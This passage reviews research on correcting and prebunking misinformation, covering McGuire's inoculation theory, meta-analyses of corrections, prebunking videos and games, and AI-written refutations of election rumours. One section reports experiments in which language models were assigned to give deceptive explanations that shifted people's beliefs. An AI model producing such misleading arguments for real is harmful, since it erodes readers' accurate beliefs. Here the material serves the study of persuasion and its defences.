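A later meta-analysis covered only misinformation about science, such as the claim that COVID-19 vaccines contain microchips. Chan and Albarracín (2023), in *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation*, combined 205 effect sizes from 74 reports with 60,861 participants. They concluded that attempts to debunk such misinformation were on average unsuccessful (*d* = 0.19, 95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.43). Corrections worked better when they were detailed, when the issue did not divide people politically, and when people were probably familiar with both sides beforehand.

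Butler and colleagues (2025) objected, in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, that the figure of 0.19 mixes two different things. Chan and Albarracín had reversed the sign of the persistence effects and averaged them with the effects of corrections. On this measure, a correction that removes half of the misinformation's influence scores zero, because it removes as much as it leaves. In the invented example, such a correction would lower belief in the Moon hoax from 32 to 23.5, which most people would call a partial success.

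In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracin (2025) defend the measure by arguing that debunking a claim means falsifying it, not just making people believe it somewhat less. They add that only 28 per cent of the experiments reported both effects, so pooling let them use far more of the data. They also dispute how badly the figure has misled others. Butler and colleagues counted 18 of 52 later papers that cited it as evidence that corrections don't work, but Chan and Albarracin accept only six of those.

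The two sides agree that corrections alone had a small but reliable effect of *d* = 0.39, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.50. This is the figure that matters for comparing a refuted argument with a bare one. It may be somewhat too high, since the published results suggest that studies of unsuccessful corrections often stay unpublished. The reply also reports the opposite bias for persistence, where studies that found little of it are missing. Chan and Albarracin are reassured that the combined results look balanced, but two opposite biases could cancel out and produce the same balance.

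The dispute over whether a chatbot's attached refutation works is about what to compare it with. After a typical correction of false science, people believe the claim less than if they had read only the misinformation, but more than if they had never read it. More detailed corrections appear to work better in both meta-analyses, which fits the earlier finding that short labels lose much of their effect within a week. But the level of detail was not randomly assigned in either meta-analysis.

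### Flaws that readers can see

Without a refutation, readers have to find the error in an argument themselves. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested whether bad logic makes an explanation less persuasive. Their main analysis covers 589 participants, who rated headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), got feedback from an AI system and could then change their rating. Some saw only a verdict, such as "This is true", while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, a model from 2020. The feedback was sometimes honest and sometimes the opposite of the truth.

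Labeling a false headline as true, with no explanation, raised belief in it by 0.71 points, and adding a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32. Deception had a larger effect on true headlines. Labeling one as false lowered belief by 1.72 points, and adding a deceptive explanation lowered it by another 0.72.

The researchers also sorted the explanations by whether they were logically valid, meaning that the verdict must be correct if the explanation is true. People rated false headlines 0.35 points lower when the deceptive explanation was invalid. Explanations had added about that much on average, so an invalid one seems to have had little more effect than the verdict alone.

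Danry and colleagues found no such protection for true headlines. The deceptive explanations argued that these headlines were false, and people rated the headlines 0.31 points lower when the explanation was invalid than when it was valid. If anything, the invalid explanations misled people more, but the difference could be due to chance. The study used just 28 headlines and did not randomly assign which ones got an invalid explanation, so other differences between the headlines may explain part of the result for false ones.

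Some readers of the false headlines probably did notice when a reason failed to support its conclusion, but it is hard to say who. People who did well on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were no better protected against the deceptive explanations, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were swayed slightly more. But in the quiz experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who enjoy demanding thinking resisted persuasion best.

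The visible flaws in the arguments used in these experiments were due in large part to the weakness of early models. In the study by Si and colleagues, people who correctly rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. One claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called this false, then gave the same places of death and burial. In other cases, the model was supposed to argue against a claim but supported it.

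In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people answered questions about a story they could not read, with advice from an AI model that had read it. They were right more often when the model argued for the wrong answer (87 per cent) than when it argued for the right one (74 per cent). The paper suggests that the model's false arguments were so clumsy that people could tell it had been assigned the wrong answer.

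Current models contradict themselves far less, so their arguments for false claims can't be counted on to have obvious flaws. In Rahman and colleagues' study with the more capable GPT-4o, judges often gave up right answers when the adviser was wrong. But Jones and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 still had trouble defending some wrong answers coherently.

### Why a better steelman hides its flaws

An honest steelman for a false claim always contains a logical gap, because valid reasoning from true premises cannot lead to a false conclusion. A writer could avoid the gap by inventing a fact, such as a film director's confession that he staged the landings, but an honest writer has to leave it in. The Moon argument, for example, concludes from a starless sky that the landings were filmed in a studio.

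In principle, a gap in an argument's reasoning helps readers resist it, because Danry and colleagues found that explanations with such a gap did less to make people believe false headlines. But someone asked to make the strongest case will try to hide the gap, and the better they hide it, the less the argument undermines itself.

Making an argument's flaws more visible therefore makes it weaker. Readers would more easily spot the flaws in a deliberately weak argument, but it would not give the debating student what she asked for or prepare her for an opponent who argues well. A strong argument serves her better, but protecting other readers then depends almost entirely on the refutation.

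As a compromise, the model could state the missing step inside the argument. It could write that the photographs show no stars, and that this is evidence of a studio only if the camera could have recorded stars in such bright light. The condition is true, it stays with the argument when someone copies it, and a reader who knows nothing about cameras can see what to look up. No experiment has compared this wording with a refutation at the end. The condition also noticeably weakens the case for the hoax, and some users would reasonably complain that they had asked for the strongest case.

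## How a weakened argument can build resistance to a stronger one

Someone who has read why the astronauts' photographs from the moon show no stars may be harder to persuade a week later by a video that uses the missing stars as evidence that the landing was faked. The psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in the early 1960s to explain this kind of resistance. Other researchers had found in 1953 that people who heard both sides of an issue resisted later propaganda better than people who heard only one. McGuire wanted to know which part of a two-sided message protected them.

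### From an untested belief to an attack

The theory starts with beliefs that people have never had to defend. McGuire called these *cultural truisms* and took his examples from health, such as the belief that people should brush their teeth after every meal. He supposed that people avoid arguments against what they believe, and so feel sure of it but have no practice defending it.

The next step is a *threat*, which in this theory means discovering that one's belief is open to attack. An explicit warning can produce it, and so can reading a counterargument. The threat motivates the person to look for ways to defend the belief. *Refutational preemption* then supplies some by explaining what is wrong with the counterargument before the person meets it at full strength. When the full attack comes, she can reject the arguments she has already seen answered and should be better able to think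 of answers to others.

Belief in the Moon landings resembles a truism for many people, who are certain of it but have never wondered why the sky in the pictures is black. Such beliefs may be less sheltered from objections than McGuire thought, however. In a pilot study for Foster (1968), *The Effects of Type of Communication Issue and Initial Opinion Strength*, students given five minutes to write arguments against various statements thought of about as many against truisms as against more disputable claims. But the theory may only require that people can't answer such objections. Foster recounts that about half the students in one of McGuire's experiments produced at most one argument when they had to defend a truism without an outline.

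In the medical analogy, a vaccine exposes the body to a virus strong enough to trigger antibodies but too weak to cause the disease. The analogy also suggests why supporting reasons should do little to protect a belief. Good food and vitamins may keep someone healthy in a germ-free room, but they don't prepare the body for a particular virus.

The vaccine analogy is inexact in several ways. The body makes its own antibodies, whereas McGuire's texts usually gave readers the refutation. A vaccine is safe because the virus itself is weakened, while a counterargument can be presented at full strength and lose its force only because a refutation follows. Vinson (1978), in *Resistance to Persuasion*, a thesis reviewing McGuire's experiments, points out that a doctor wouldn't vaccinate against one strain of flu to protect a patient from another. Yet refuting one argument can sometimes protect people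 against different ones.

### The first experiment and its replication

McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis published the first test in 1961. Students read or wrote defences of health truisms, and two days later read an attack on them. A *supportive defence* gave only reasons for the belief. A *refutational defence* mentioned the arguments the attack would use and refuted them. Students rated each belief on a 15-point scale, where 15 meant definitely true.

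The table uses the averages that Vinson gives, combined across the reading and writing versions of each defence.

| Defence | Belief without an attack | Belief after the attack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Supportive | 14.3 | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| Refutational | 13.9 | 10.3 | 3.6 |

How much a defence helped can be expressed as a share of the damage that the attack did to undefended beliefs:

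share of damage prevented = (belief after defence and attack − belief after attack alone) ÷ (belief with neither − belief after attack alone)

The refutational defence prevented about 60 per cent of the drop in belief that the attack would otherwise have caused, or (10.3 − 6.6) ÷ (12.6 − 6.6). The supportive defence prevented only about 13 per cent. It produced the strongest belief before the attack but very little resistance to it, which McGuire called the "paper tiger" effect. Measuring belief only before the attack would therefore have made the supportive defence look like the better one.

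The method protects whatever people already believe, true or not. One of McGuire's truisms was that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray to detect tuberculosis. Doctors no longer recommend this, so his students had learned to resist arguments that were partly right.

Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023), in *Sixty Years Later*, repeated the experiment with 679 Dutch students and two beliefs, about the benefits of antibiotics and the importance of investing in education. Students rated both beliefs after reading a defence or nothing, then read the attack two to seven days later and rated the beliefs again. Belief fell by 1.40 points after a refutational defence, 2.40 after a supportive one and 2.22 after none. The refutational defence reduced the fall by 0.82 points, or 37 per cent, compared with no defence.

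Part of that advantage came from a lower starting point. At the first rating, two to seven days before the attack, students who had just read the refutational defence averaged 12.91 and those who had read nothing averaged 13.13. After the attack, the averages fell to 11.51 and 10.91. The inoculated students' average fell 0.82 points less, but it ended 0.60 points higher because it had started 0.22 points lower.

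That difference in starting points was not reliable overall, but it exceeded four standard errors for education, where inoculated students began at 13.26 and untreated students at 13.87. The refuted arguments may have weakened some readers' belief before helping them defend it. They can't account for the whole gap, though, because an essay containing only reasons to invest in education also left belief lower, at 13.45. For antibiotics, inoculated students started slightly higher than untreated ones, but the defence did not reliably reduce the fall in belief after the attack.

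Fransen and colleagues also excluded 188 students who rated either belief below 10 before the attack. If the refutational defence had persuaded many readers that a belief was false, this rule would have removed them from the results. But the final groups were similar in size: 233 students had read the refutational defence, 234 had read a supportive defence and 212 had read neither. The rule therefore can't have removed many more students from the first group than from the others.

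### Before or after the attack

A chatbot that writes a steelman and then refutes it puts the attack first. McGuire later tested both orders in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (McGuire, 1961). The 168 students read defences and attacks of about 600 words each, one straight after the other, and rated their beliefs in the same session. Some refutations addressed the two arguments in the attack, and others addressed two different arguments against the same belief.

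Belief averaged 12.44 among students who read nothing about a truism and 9.94 among those who read only the attack.

| Defence | Belief if it came before the attack | Belief if it came after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive only | 10.54 | 10.42 |
| Refutation of the attack's arguments | 12.16 | 12.31 |
| Refutation of other arguments | 9.96 | 9.62 |
| Supportive, plus refutation of the attack's arguments | 11.51 | 12.19 |
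| Supportive, plus refutation of other arguments | 11.25 | 11.66 |

Whether students read the defence before or after the attack made no reliable difference. McGuire had expected defences to work better after the attack, because by then students would have seen that their beliefs needed defending. He thought the order might matter more with longer gaps between the texts.

Refuting the attack's own arguments preserved almost all of the original belief, whether the refutation came before or after the attack. Refuting other arguments had no effect by itself, but adding reasons for the belief made up for most of that weakness. If a refutation of the Moon hoax can't cover every argument a reader will meet, it should therefore also include positive evidence for the landings, such as the rocks the astronauts brought back.

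### Protection against arguments nobody refuted

Papageorgis and McGuire had obtained a more encouraging result in a companion study. They tested whether refuting some counterarguments to a belief would also help people resist others (University of Florida, *Inoculation and Prebunking*, 2021). McGuire reports that it did, and that his own experiment, unlike that study, left no time between the defence and the attack. He suggested that refuting unrelated arguments works mainly by alarming people, who then need a few days to think of reasons for their belief.

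In one experiment of this kind, reported by Vinson, a week passed between the defence and the attack. The attack alone lowered belief from 13.23 to 5.73. Students who had earlier read refutations of arguments not used in the attack ended at 8.70, so the defence prevented about 40 per cent of this drop. Students who had read refutations of the attack's own arguments did not do reliably better than that group.

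The same experiment suggests why the protection spread. Students rated the attack's arguments at about 54 out of 70 for credibility if they had read no defence, and at about 45 to 47 if they had read either kind of refutation. Those who had read a refutation also tended to write more arguments of their own, but that difference could easily have been chance. The evidence therefore better supports a general loss of confidence in attacks on the belief than McGuire's idea that people collect new reasons to hold it. If that is the explanation, someone who has seen the argument about the stars refuted may dismiss an argument about crooked shadows without knowing what is wrong with it. This helps when the new argument is bad, but the same loss of confidence would also make people more likely to dismiss a good one.

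### What the pooled experiments found about threat and delay

A 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains combined 54 tests of inoculation and found that it produced more resistance than either a supportive message or no message. Fransen and colleagues, who include Rains, report the effects as *f*, which is half of *d* when two groups are equally large. On that conversion, the average advantage was about *d* = 0.4 over no message and 0.2 over a supportive one. The replication found advantages of about 0.4 over no message and 0.5 over a supportive one. The meta-analysis includes none of McGuire's own experiments because he did not report enough statistical detail.

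The pooled results fit the theory's main prediction better than its account of how inoculation works. Refuting different arguments protected people as well as refuting the ones used in the attack. Studies with more threat did not find reliably more resistance. A moderate delay between treatment and attack did not improve protection either, although McGuire had expected resistance to build up at first and then fade.

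McGuire had some direct evidence for both ideas. In one experiment that Vinson describes, refutations of different arguments protected people better after two days than immediately. In another, warning people of an attack raised their belief after it from 10.93 to 11.67, and all of the improvement came from those who had read supportive defences. Readers of a refutational defence already know that arguments against their belief exist, so a warning adds little. Nearly any refutational text therefore contains some threat, which may also be why the pooled studies show no effect of threat. McGuire predicted an initial rise in protection mainly against arguments that nobody had refuted, so an average over all kinds of attack could hide it.

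*Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a 2023 meta-analysis of 42 studies, examined misinformation rather than truisms. Inoculated people found misinformation less credible (*d* = −0.36), an effect similar in size to inoculation's advantage over no message in the older analysis. They were not reliably less willing to share it.

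### Refuting a specific false claim about climate science

Most discredited claims that people ask chatbots about are more contested than the benefits of toothbrushing. In 2017, Sander van der Linden, Anthony Leiserowitz and two colleagues tested inoculation on one such claim, that scientists disagree about whether humans are warming the planet. They asked more than 2,000 Americans to estimate what share of climate scientists accept that humans are the cause. The average estimate rose by about 20 points among people who read that the share is 97 per cent. It fell by about 9 points among people who saw only a website presenting a petition, supposedly signed by over 31,000 scientists who reject the danger. Among people who saw the correct figure and then the petition, it barely changed.

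Two other groups also read a warning between the correct figure and the petition. One group's text warned only that politically motivated groups try to make scientists seem divided. The other group's text added that some of the petition's signatures were fake, including Charles Darwin's, and that fewer than 1 per cent of the signatories had a background in climate science. The general warning preserved about 6.5 points of the 20-point gain, and the warning with the refutation preserved about 13.

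This study is one of the few to directly compare something like a flag with a flag plus a refutation, and adding the refutation doubled the benefit. The protection was still incomplete, even though the refutation addressed the same petition that people were about to see. According to *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*, the effect held for both Democrats and Republicans. Experiments that John Cook and colleagues published in the same year suggest that explaining the misleading technique can also work. A description of how tobacco companies had used fake experts neutralised much of the petition's effect without mentioning the petition.

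### What "weakened" means for a steelman

McGuire warned that the weakened argument must not be strong enough to persuade the reader. A steelman is the strongest honest argument for a claim, so it matters what made the arguments in these experiments weak.

In McGuire's texts, the weakened arguments were weak mainly because they were short. The defence of yearly check-ups, for example, opened by mentioning two objections, that they would swamp medical facilities and that they would interfere with specialisation in medicine, and then spent two paragraphs refuting them. The attack made the same two points but spent its 600 words developing them with supposed facts. Readers of the defence therefore saw an outline of the argument and a detailed answer. A steelman with a short rebuttal instead gives more space to the argument than to the answer.

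An argument can also be weak because it was poor to begin with. Refuting a poor argument is easy and safe, but a reader who has only seen a chatbot dismiss the idea that the Moon is made of cheese hasn't learned that camera exposure explains why no stars appear in Moon landing photos. A poor version of an argument may work like a different argument. In McGuire's single-session experiment, refuting one argument gave no protection against different ones, though it did when more time passed. A poor argument also poses little threat, so it may not prompt people to prepare for a better one.

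The third possibility is a strong argument that the text answers in full, which is what a refuted steelman should be. In the closest test, part of McGuire's experiment, reading the full attack did almost no immediate harm to students' belief when a refutation of about the same length followed it. Belief averaged 12.31 among students who read both, compared with 12.44 among those who read nothing and 9.94 among those who read only the attack.

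The data also do not support the fear that reading the full attack does harm that a refutation can't undo. Students who read only a refutation averaged 11.30, a point lower than those who read the attack as well. This is not enough to conclude that the attack helped, because some groups had as few as 24 people and the theory offers no obvious reason for such a result.

This experiment was unusually favourable to the refutation. Students started out nearly certain of the belief, spent up to five minutes on each text underlining its main points, and could not stop reading after the attack. They received no second attack, so the result can't show whether a fully answered steelman builds more resistance than a brief mention of the same argument. To find out, researchers would have to give both groups the same refutation and show them the hoax video a week later.

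The stronger the argument, the more complete the refutation has to be. If an argument raises belief by *a* points and the refutation removes a share *r* of that increase, then

remaining increase = *a* × (1 − *r*)

Suppose an honest steelman raises belief by 7.8 points, the estimate from the truth-constrained conversations. A brief correction like the one in the trickle-down experiment, which removed about 43 per cent of the increase, would leave 4.4 points. A refutation as effective as the one that followed McGuire's attack, which removed about 95 per cent, would leave 0.4. Even if the steelman were twice as persuasive, that refutation would leave less than one point. The quality of the answer can therefore matter more than whether the argument is one paragraph or five, although these figures are only illustrative because the percentages come from very different experiments.

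### Readers who already doubt the truth or believe the claim

McGuire studied beliefs that people were almost certain of, and he expected different results for controversial beliefs. People who know their belief is disputed already have a reason to pay attention to supporting evidence, so a supportive defence should help them more.

Pryor and Steinfatt's 1978 study, as Vinson describes it, tested this with beliefs at three levels. Supportive defences did protect beliefs in statements that people thought probably or definitely true. They did nothing for statements that people rated between 7 and 9 on the 15-point scale, close to "uncertain". For those statements, refuting the attack's own arguments protected people both immediately and a week later, while refuting other arguments protected them only immediately. An undecided reader of the Moon text therefore needs answers to the arguments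 she is likely to meet, and general evidence for the landings may not be enough.

A person who already believes that NASA faked the Moon landings has no correct belief to protect. Researchers call treating such people *therapeutic inoculation*. The text must first persuade the reader and then protect the new belief, which is harder. Van der Linden and colleagues cite a systematic review that found larger effects for prebunking than for debunking conspiracy theories. The difference may partly reflect the people studied, since those who receive a debunking are more likely to believe the theory already. Costello and colleagues' corrective conversations show that a refutation can work after persuasion, but their participants had believed the AI's case for only a few minutes.

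For a committed believer in the hoax, the parts of the Moon text also switch roles, so the steelman supports his belief and the attached refutation attacks it. McGuire's results suggest that a steelman containing only reasons for the hoax would immediately make him more certain, but wouldn't make his belief much harder to change. A skilful writer, though, would also bring up the Moon rocks and explain them away. That passage would work like a refutational defence, since it raises the best evidence against the reader's belief and answers it. It could leave him better prepared to reject evidence for the landings, including the refutation that follows. None of these experiments tested this, but nothing in McGuire's method limits it to true beliefs.

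## Whether prebunking sharpens judgement or only breeds doubt

The students who trusted attacks on their beliefs less after reading refutations may have become better at recognising bad arguments, or just harder to convince of anything. Research on *prebunking*, any warning or refutation that people receive before the misinformation, has to separate these two effects, and researchers disagree about which they have found.

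### Discernment and response bias

Suppose a course trains people to spot false headlines. Before the course, they accept 80 per cent of true headlines and 40 per cent of false ones. Afterwards, they accept 70 per cent of the true ones and 28 per cent of the false ones. Belief in false headlines has dropped by 12 points, but belief in true headlines has also dropped, by 10 points. A researcher who tested only false headlines would miss the second drop and call the course a success.

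Psychologists handle this problem with signal detection theory, which Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* traces to studies of radar operators in the Second World War. The theory assumes that every headline strikes a reader as more or less true. True headlines seem truer on average than false ones, but the two overlap, so the reader sets a cut-off and accepts whatever lies above it. *Discernment* (*d*′) is how far apart true and false headlines seem to the reader on average, and *response bias* (*c*) is the position of the cut-off.

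*d*′ = *z*(share of true headlines accepted) − *z*(share of false headlines accepted)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(share of true headlines accepted) + *z*(share of false headlines accepted)]

Here *z* turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent about 1 and 16 per cent about −1. A positive *c* means the reader leans towards calling headlines false.

| | Before the course | After the course |
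|---|---|---|
| True headlines accepted | 80% | 70% |
| False headlines accepted | 40% | 28% |
| Discernment (*d*′) | 1.09 | 1.11 |
| Response bias (*c*) | −0.29 | 0.03 |

These people tell true headlines from false ones about as well as before. They have only become less willing to believe headlines in general.

Whether the extra doubt does harm depends on how much of what participants read is true. If 90 of every 100 headlines are true, their mistakes rise from 22 per hundred before the course to about 30 after it. If 90 of every 100 are false, their mistakes fall from 38 to about 28. People also seem to lean towards doubt without any training. *Belief in & interventions against misinformation* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) summarises 303 results from 67 papers. People rated true news as more accurate than false news in 298 of those results, but in 203 they made slightly more mistakes about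 true news than about false news.

Many experimenters measure discernment more simply, by subtracting the average rating of false items from that of true ones. On this measure, greater doubt can look like better discernment. Very trusting readers who accept 95 per cent of true headlines and 71 per cent of false ones also have a *d*′ of about 1.1, but the gap is only 24 points. If they raised their cut-off until they accepted 70 per cent of true headlines and 28 per cent of false ones, the gap would grow to 42 points, although they would be no better at telling the two apart.

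### Teaching people to recognise techniques

Refuting false claims one at a time is slow, and nobody can refute a rumour that hasn't started. Some researchers therefore teach people to recognise methods that many false claims share. Van der Linden and colleagues call this *technique-based* inoculation, as opposed to *issue-based* inoculation, which deals with a particular claim.

The best-known prebunking materials are five videos of about a minute and a half each, which Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) tested in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*. The videos cover emotionally manipulative language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies (presenting two options as if there were no others), scapegoating and attacks on a person instead of an argument. Each video warns viewers that someone may try to mislead them, explains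 the technique and illustrates it with harmless, made-up examples. The incoherence video uses a scene from the animated comedy *Family Guy*.

In five experiments with 5,416 Americans, participants watched either one of the videos or a neutral one. They then rated ten invented social media posts, each shown at random in a manipulative or a neutral version. The table shows how much each video improved their ability to tell the two versions apart, in standard deviations (*d*). An asterisk marks effects that were not statistically reliable.

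| Video | Recognising the technique | Judging which posts to trust | Choosing which posts to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherence | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10* |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10* | 0.11* |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

On average, the effect on trust was less than half the effect on recognition. People can evidently learn to recognise a trick without changing their opinion of the post that uses it. A sixth experiment repeated the test of the emotional language video a year later, and the effects (0.67, 0.44 and 0.34) were larger than in the first test.

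These scores measure how well people recognise manipulation, not falsehood. Roozenbeek and colleagues note that the manipulative posts did not always make untrue claims. A similar headline was a false choice between improving the country's schools and dealing with street crime, but it contained no fact that anyone could check. A true warning about a dangerous medicine may also use frightening language.

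The researchers then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube. Within a day, they asked some of the people who had seen one, and a similar group who had not, a single question about which technique a headline used. From 22,632 answers, they estimated an effect of *h* = 0.09, where *h* measures the difference between two percentages. If about half the answers are right, that is a gain of four or five percentage points. The effect was just below 0.10, the smallest that they had said in advance would interest them. It was 0.13 for the video about false dichotomies and 0.05 for the one about emotional language.

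Later videos have reached far more people. Before the 2024 European elections, Google and its partners showed three of them to more than 120 million YouTube users. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* tested these videos on 19,735 people aged 45 and over and again found small effects, between 0.08 and 0.38 standard deviations.

It is harder to show that such videos change what people do. In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (2025), Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues describe two campaigns on Twitter, now X, that aimed the emotional language video or a control video at followers of accounts that had posted misinformation. In the first campaign, about 0.47 per cent of the links each group posted led to unreliable sites. But because of how the platform selected users for advertisements, only about 7.5 per cent of the sample could have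 seen a video. An effect would have been almost impossible to detect, so the result is weak evidence about whether the video works.

### The dispute over the evidence

Two of the best-known treatments are *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, browser games in which players produce misinformation. Early studies reported that players became better at spotting fake news. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed data from five of these studies.

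They used a form of signal detection analysis for rating scales. Each step on a scale from 1 to 7 can serve as a cut-off, and each cut-off gives the percentages of true and false items rated at or above it. Plotting these pairs of percentages produces a curve. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, regardless of which cut-off a reader would use to separate true from false. For the readers in the invented example, it would be about 78 per cent.

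Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found that, when the true and fake items were comparable, the games made players more inclined to call all news false but no better at telling true from fake. They consider this potentially worse than doing nothing, because failing to believe the truth can be more dangerous than believing a falsehood. Someone who rejects sound evidence for COVID-19 vaccines may refuse one, whereas the main danger of believing that 5G masts cause the disease is damage to the masts.

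*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* describes a replication in which playing the game made people more sceptical but had little if any effect on their ability to tell true from false. It also points out that one of the original studies showed players three true tweets and left them out of its report. The replication couldn't determine whether tweets seemed less true to players after the game or whether players only used the rating scale more strictly.

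Researchers who had developed some of the treatments then answered with a much larger analysis. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) combined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It found that both games and videos helped people tell reliable from unreliable news, without making them more sceptical or more gullible overall. Two of the researchers, Sander van der Linden and Stephan Lewandowsky, had also worked on the five videos.

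According to Stafford, who praises the research group for publishing its data and analysis plan, all 33 experiments came from the group's own studies. That doesn't make the result wrong, but if the experiments share a flaw, adding more of them won't remove it. For example, the researchers might have chosen fake items with unrealistically obvious signs of manipulation. People could then learn to spot those signs without getting any better at judging the misinformation they actually meet. Stafford became more inclined to believe that inoculation works, but still had doubts.

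Stafford also cites a 2024 study by Hoes and colleagues as independent evidence that inoculation makes people more sceptical without making them better at telling true from false. Guo and colleagues cite the same study for the effects of fact-checks and media literacy tips. The study is therefore better evidence for the general claim that attempts to fight misinformation can breed doubt than for the specific claim that inoculation does.

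An analysis by a different team weakly supports the critics. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* pooled the individual answers of 30,530 people from 30 experiments on several kinds of prebunking. The figures in its supplement are on the *d*′ and *c* scales, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

| Treatment | Change in discernment | Change in response bias |
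|---|---|---|
| Inoculation | 0.00 (−0.13 to 0.14) | 0.10 (0.01 to 0.21) |
| Media literacy training | 0.08 (0.00 to 0.16) | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.16) |
| Reminders to think about accuracy | 0.04 (−0.10 to 0.20) | 0.00 (−0.09 to 0.09) |
| Payment for correct answers | 0.20 (0.09 to 0.31) | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.05) |

A 0.10 change in response bias means people accept up to four percentage points fewer of both true and false items. This is about a third of the shift in the invented example.

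The main analysis included only 729 inoculated people, so it doesn't rule out a small improvement in discernment from inoculation. The researchers also excluded more than a quarter of the participants, partly because they had to treat answers at the exact midpoint of a scale as missing. The clearest result is that payment improved discernment without adding doubt. People apparently know more than they use, and they make some mistakes because they don't try very hard.

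Other reviews are less conclusive. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* found a modest improvement in discernment (*d* = 0.20), but only 12 of its 42 studies had measured it. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* covers 85,373 people but only their reactions to misleading content, so it can't separate discernment from doubt. In mid-2025, Pfänder and Altay were still collecting data for an independent analysis, and thought it unclear whether such treatments help people tell true from false or only make them more sceptical.

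The evidence is compatible with prebunking producing a small improvement in discernment, and the largest analysis supports this. But the researchers who report the improvement most confidently are testing their own treatments, and independent reanalyses and replications of the game studies have mostly found that the games increase doubt rather than discernment.

### AI-written refutations of election rumours

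Prebunking can also mean having a chatbot refute a particular claim, which is closer to McGuire's original method than videos about techniques are. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 5,432 registered American voters just before the 2024 presidential election. Van der Linden was again one of the researchers.

Each participant received one of two topics, voting by noncitizens or errors in voter rolls. Some read GPT-4o's refutations of two rumours about that topic or discussed the same material with a scripted chatbot. The others read or discussed neutral AI-written material, for example about planning when to vote. Then everyone read two short, real articles that put forward the rumours, such as one about "ghost voters" in New Mexico, and rated from 0 to 10 how far they agreed with them. One to three weeks later, after the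 election, 4,385 participants answered the questions again.

| Outcome (scale from 0 to 10) | Effect immediately | Effect after the election |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the refuted rumours | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Belief in rumours about the other topic | −0.48 | −0.44 |
| Confidence in the national vote count | +0.16 | +0.08 (not reliable) |

The refutations did more than cancel the effect of the articles. Belief in the rumours started at about 4.7 in both groups. It rose by about 0.19 points among people who read the articles after neutral material, and fell by about 0.13 among those who had first seen the refutations. Still, the difference of 0.32 is only about 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. This average includes people in the treatment group who barely looked at the material, and Linegar and colleagues found stronger effects when they left those people out.

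The refutations had a less lasting effect on confidence in the election, probably because the result itself changed that confidence so much. Republicans, whose candidate won, became far more confident that officials had counted the votes correctly, and this increase was several times larger than the refutations' effect.

A plain article seemed to reduce belief in the rumours about as much as a conversation with a chatbot. But the comparison is weak, because the researchers assigned nine in ten people to the chatbot and only 624 to the article. Judging by the margin of error for the whole sample, the estimate for the article must have been uncertain by about 0.3 points in either direction, which is as large as the effect. The experiment could therefore have missed a substantial difference between the two formats. Still, nothing in the results suggests that a developer needs to build a chatbot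 to get most of the benefit.

The drop in belief about the other topic is hard to interpret. Linegar and colleagues take it as a sign of broader resistance to election misinformation, but it could also mean that people had become reluctant to believe anything bad about elections. Every rumour in the study was false and made elections look less trustworthy, so a more discerning voter and a more trusting one would have given the same answers. The study would have needed to include true reports of problems, such as a real error in a county's voter list, to tell them apart.

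In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, participants judged true and false statements, some supporting climate action and some arguing for delay. People who had received an inoculation focused on accuracy became slightly better at rejecting false arguments for delay (an effect of about 0.1 standard deviations). Their judgements of the other three kinds of statement, including true arguments for delay, hardly changed, so this small gain did not come from rejecting all arguments for delay.

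### A briefing on persuasion strategies

If prebunking risks teaching people to distrust persuasive language in general, one remedy is to tell them that such language doesn't prove a claim false. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried this in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*. They had an AI model label the persuasion tactics in 214,646 claims that fact-checkers had reviewed in 51 languages, and grouped the results into 13 strategies. Appeals to authority and appeals to emotion each appeared in about 65 per cent of the claims. Conspiracy theories, fabricated information and appeals to fear appeared together more often than chance would predict.

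In the experiment, 749 Americans were split into five groups. Those who got the full briefing read about the 13 strategies, practised identifying them on three claims and were cautioned that a claim can use a strategy and still be true. The other groups got the strategies alone, the caution alone, a prompt to think about accuracy, or nothing. Everyone then rated 7 true claims and 13 false, AI-written claims from 1 to 7.

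On average, the full briefing widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, but the difference was not statistically significant. With about 150 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of that size. For topics that participants called unfamiliar, the gap grew by 0.42 points (95 per cent interval 0.03 to 0.80), compared with 0.04 for familiar ones. Guo and colleagues suggest that people who lack the facts have to judge a claim by how it is presented, so they gain most from knowing the usual tricks.

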